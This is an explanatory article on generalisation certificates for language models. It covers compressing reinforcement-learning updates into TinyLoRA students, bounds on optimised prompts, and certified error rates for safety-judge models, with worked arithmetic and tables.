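A language model picks each token at random from probabilities that depend on its weights, so the source of randomness differs between models. For the union bound, Zhu and colleagues wanted a single source that is the same for all models, and they obtained it from a known identity. If you add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the largest sum, you pick each token with exactly its original probability.

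Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, with logarithms of −0.36 and −1.20. Adding noise of 0.2 to A and 1.5 to B gives sums of −0.16 and 0.30, so the model writes B, which has the larger sum. With the same noise, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has sums of 0.09 and −0.80, so it writes A. Over many draws of the noise, the first model still writes A 70% of the time. Each model's whole answer is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise for every position in the text, so a prompt together with its noise serves as a training example.

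The method extends to tasks where the model takes several turns, for instance by querying a database and reading the results before it answers. If the database always gives the same response to the same query, the proof does not change. If its responses are random, one can treat the randomness as further noise, as long as the environment does not change between training and use.

The trick is elegant but not strictly necessary for the certificate. A model's average reward on a prompt is a fixed number, so the union bound applies to it directly. Zhu and colleagues generated the answers for the certificate after training, so Hoeffding's inequality can account for the remaining randomness in the finished model's answers without a union bound. This would tighten the maths certificate by about a point.

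### A teacher, a student and five levels

For 10,000 prompts, δ = 0.05 and many samples per prompt, the arithmetic shows how short an update has to be. A 100-bit update gives

√( (69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7) / 20,000 ) = 0.064

so the certified accuracy is 6.4 points below the measured accuracy. An update 14,796 times as long, with about 1.48 million bits, gives 7.2, a penalty of more than 700 points. To keep the penalty below 10 points, the update can't exceed about 267 bits, roughly the space that eight ordinary 32-bit numbers take.

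Zhu and colleagues therefore built a procedure in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights.

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning, using a LoRA update of ordinary size.
2. Train a student, which also starts from the base model, to imitate the teacher. The student writes answers itself, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's update, in a form called TinyLoRA, has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices. Everything else in the update follows from the base model and a fixed random seed.
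3. Round the resulting 3,984 numbers to five shared levels.

Each level takes 16 bits to state, and the choice of five levels from ten possible settings adds 4 bits. The rest of the description is an efficient code for the rounded numbers. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers fall on one level near zero, so the code takes less than one bit per number. The updates for maths and for Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries) use the levels more evenly and take about two bits per number. On average, the students' updates were 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'.

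The imitation stage matters because a correct-or-wrong reward provides little information for training a tiny update, while a teacher provides feedback on every token. Training the same TinyLoRA update by reinforcement learning alone lowered the certified accuracy by 15% on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with the smallest LoRA update made the bound vacuous.

### Percentages and percentage points

Zhu and colleagues report that certified accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 percentage points and came within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy. For Text-to-SQL, calculating with the wider range of rewards used in training gives a certified accuracy of 56%, compared with 4% for the base model and 64% for the student.

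The second range follows from the formula. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts with 64 answers each, which adds a margin of 2.2 points for the smaller sample. The total penalties at δ = 0.05, calculated from the published lengths, are:

| Domain | Prompts | Bits in the update | Penalty for the update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 points | 10.9 points |
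| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |

Students reportedly kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, measured as a ratio. In absolute terms, imitation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on tasks other than Text-to-SQL, a loss about as large as the penalty in the bound.

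Zhu and colleagues tried ten numbers of levels and reported the tightest bound. They added 4 bits to the description to account for this choice, but did not adjust the margin for the smaller sample, which is valid only if the model was chosen without looking at that sample. Dividing that margin's share of δ by ten would correct this and widen the margin by 0.6 points.

### The search is free, the final model is not

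The bound holds for all updates at once, so it does not matter how the user found the one they keep. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the capacity used in the search from the capacity counted in the penalty. The teacher's update takes tens of millions of bits, which would give a penalty of several hundred points on the maths prompts. But the penalty does not include those bits, because the student can be rebuilt from the base model and its own few thousand bits.

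The description must include any property of the student that the code does not fix beforehand. Someone who tried many random seeds and kept the best would have to add bits for the seed. The saving also applies only if a short update can reproduce what the long search found. A teacher that had memorised its prompts could not transfer that knowledge to the student in 7,726 bits, so the student's training accuracy would fall and the certificate would weaken.

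### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the student, not its more accurate teacher, and only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three domains, and the maths student did best. Its certified accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. These figures come from labelled prompts in the new domain that were not used in training, so the bound is an ordinary held-out bound and does not depend on description length.

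The base model must be independent of the prompts used in the bound. The maths prompts come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If its developers trained on that collection, neither the certificate nor a held-out bound on the same prompts is valid. It is unknown whether updates of a few thousand bits can also improve much larger models.

A held-out bound would also have taken less data away from training here than the comparison with scarce data suggests. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps on batches of 64 prompts, so the two final runs used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 maths prompts. Even if the trial runs to set the learning rate used different prompts, most of the collection was not used in training. A test on 4,096 unused prompts has a margin of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, needs no compression and applies to the teacher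 too. If only 25,600 prompts had existed, the penalty for the maths update would have been 36 points, so the tight certificates depend on a large stock of prompts that were not used in training.

The result still matters for what it shows about learning, because most of what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning fits into less than a kilobyte on top of the base model, which leaves little room for memorised answers.

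### Prompts as models

The shortest update to a language model is a change of prompt. Many people improve a prompt by trying variations on a few labelled examples, which is a search over a very large class of prompts. In 2023 Victor Akinwande and colleagues treated each prompt as a model and used the probability that a second language model gives its text as the prior. When the posterior is a single prompt, its KL divergence from the prior is −ln of that probability, which is smaller for natural wording than for strange wording. With thousands of examples, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

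Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, studied tasks with fewer than 300 examples, where the divergence of even an ordinary sentence is large compared with m. They shortened the description by giving the second model an introduction, such as a sentence explaining that the task is to detect hate speech, before it assigns the probabilities. On a public hate speech data set, they optimised prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash using the bound as the objective.

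Their search tests weak prompts on fewer examples, so they also recalculated each bound as if every prompt had been tested on 160. The table gives the recalculated bounds, which hold with probability 90%.

| Prompt | Introduction in the prior | Length in bits | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | None | 57 | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| Written by hand | Written by hand | 39 | 14.5% | 64.4% |
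| Optimised for accuracy | Written by hand | 120 | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| Optimised for the bound | None | 64 | 14.9% | 73.4% |
| Optimised for the bound | Written by hand | 25 | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Optimised for the bound | Optimised | 42 | 10.4% | 58.7% |

Before the adjustment, the hand-written prompt with no introduction had a bound of 197.7%. The 25-bit prompt is "Is this hate speech?", and its bound of 46.8% needed no adjustment. The prompt optimised for accuracy alone is a long sentence that lists race, religion and other characteristics, and it is no better on new examples. The 95% confidence intervals for test error all overlap. The optimised introduction came from prompts found in an earlier run on the same task, so its bound is valid only if that run used different examples.

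The 46.8% bound matches the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form, and exact inversion with the same numbers gives a tighter 37.0%. A prompt fixed in advance that got 13.1% of 160 examples wrong would have a held-out certificate of about 19.5% at the same confidence, so the 25 bits account for most of the gap between the certificate and the training error.

### Judges

Lamb and colleagues apply description length to language models that judge whether text is safe. They compute their certificate by inverting the kl bound exactly, with b + c bits as the KL divergence.

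Lamb and colleagues build their shortest updates from an existing variant of TinyLoRA, in which all the matrices in a layer share the same trainable numbers. They shorten the updates further by using one rounding scale for the whole model. For a judge with 32 layers, one number per layer and two bits per number, the numbers take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, while a single scale adds 16, for a total of 80.

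The table shows their smallest and largest data sets. The ranges cover five judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

| Data set | Labelled examples | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are 0.6 to 1.8 points above the test errors, the tightest of any in this section. On Egida the gap is 19 to 24 points, which is close to what the formula predicts. For a total description of 100 bits and a training error of 17%, the formula gives a bound of 36.9% with 792 examples and 17.9% with 300,567. Ordinary LoRA updates take 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe, and their certificates are vacuous on both data sets. But on BeaverTails the judges with ordinary updates have test errors 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than the compressed judges, so compressing a judge to certify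 it makes it less accurate.

Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with held-out bounds, computed by setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the examples. When the held-out share was very small, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at a share of about 10% on the two smallest data sets and about 1% on one with 28,984 examples. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 points of each other.
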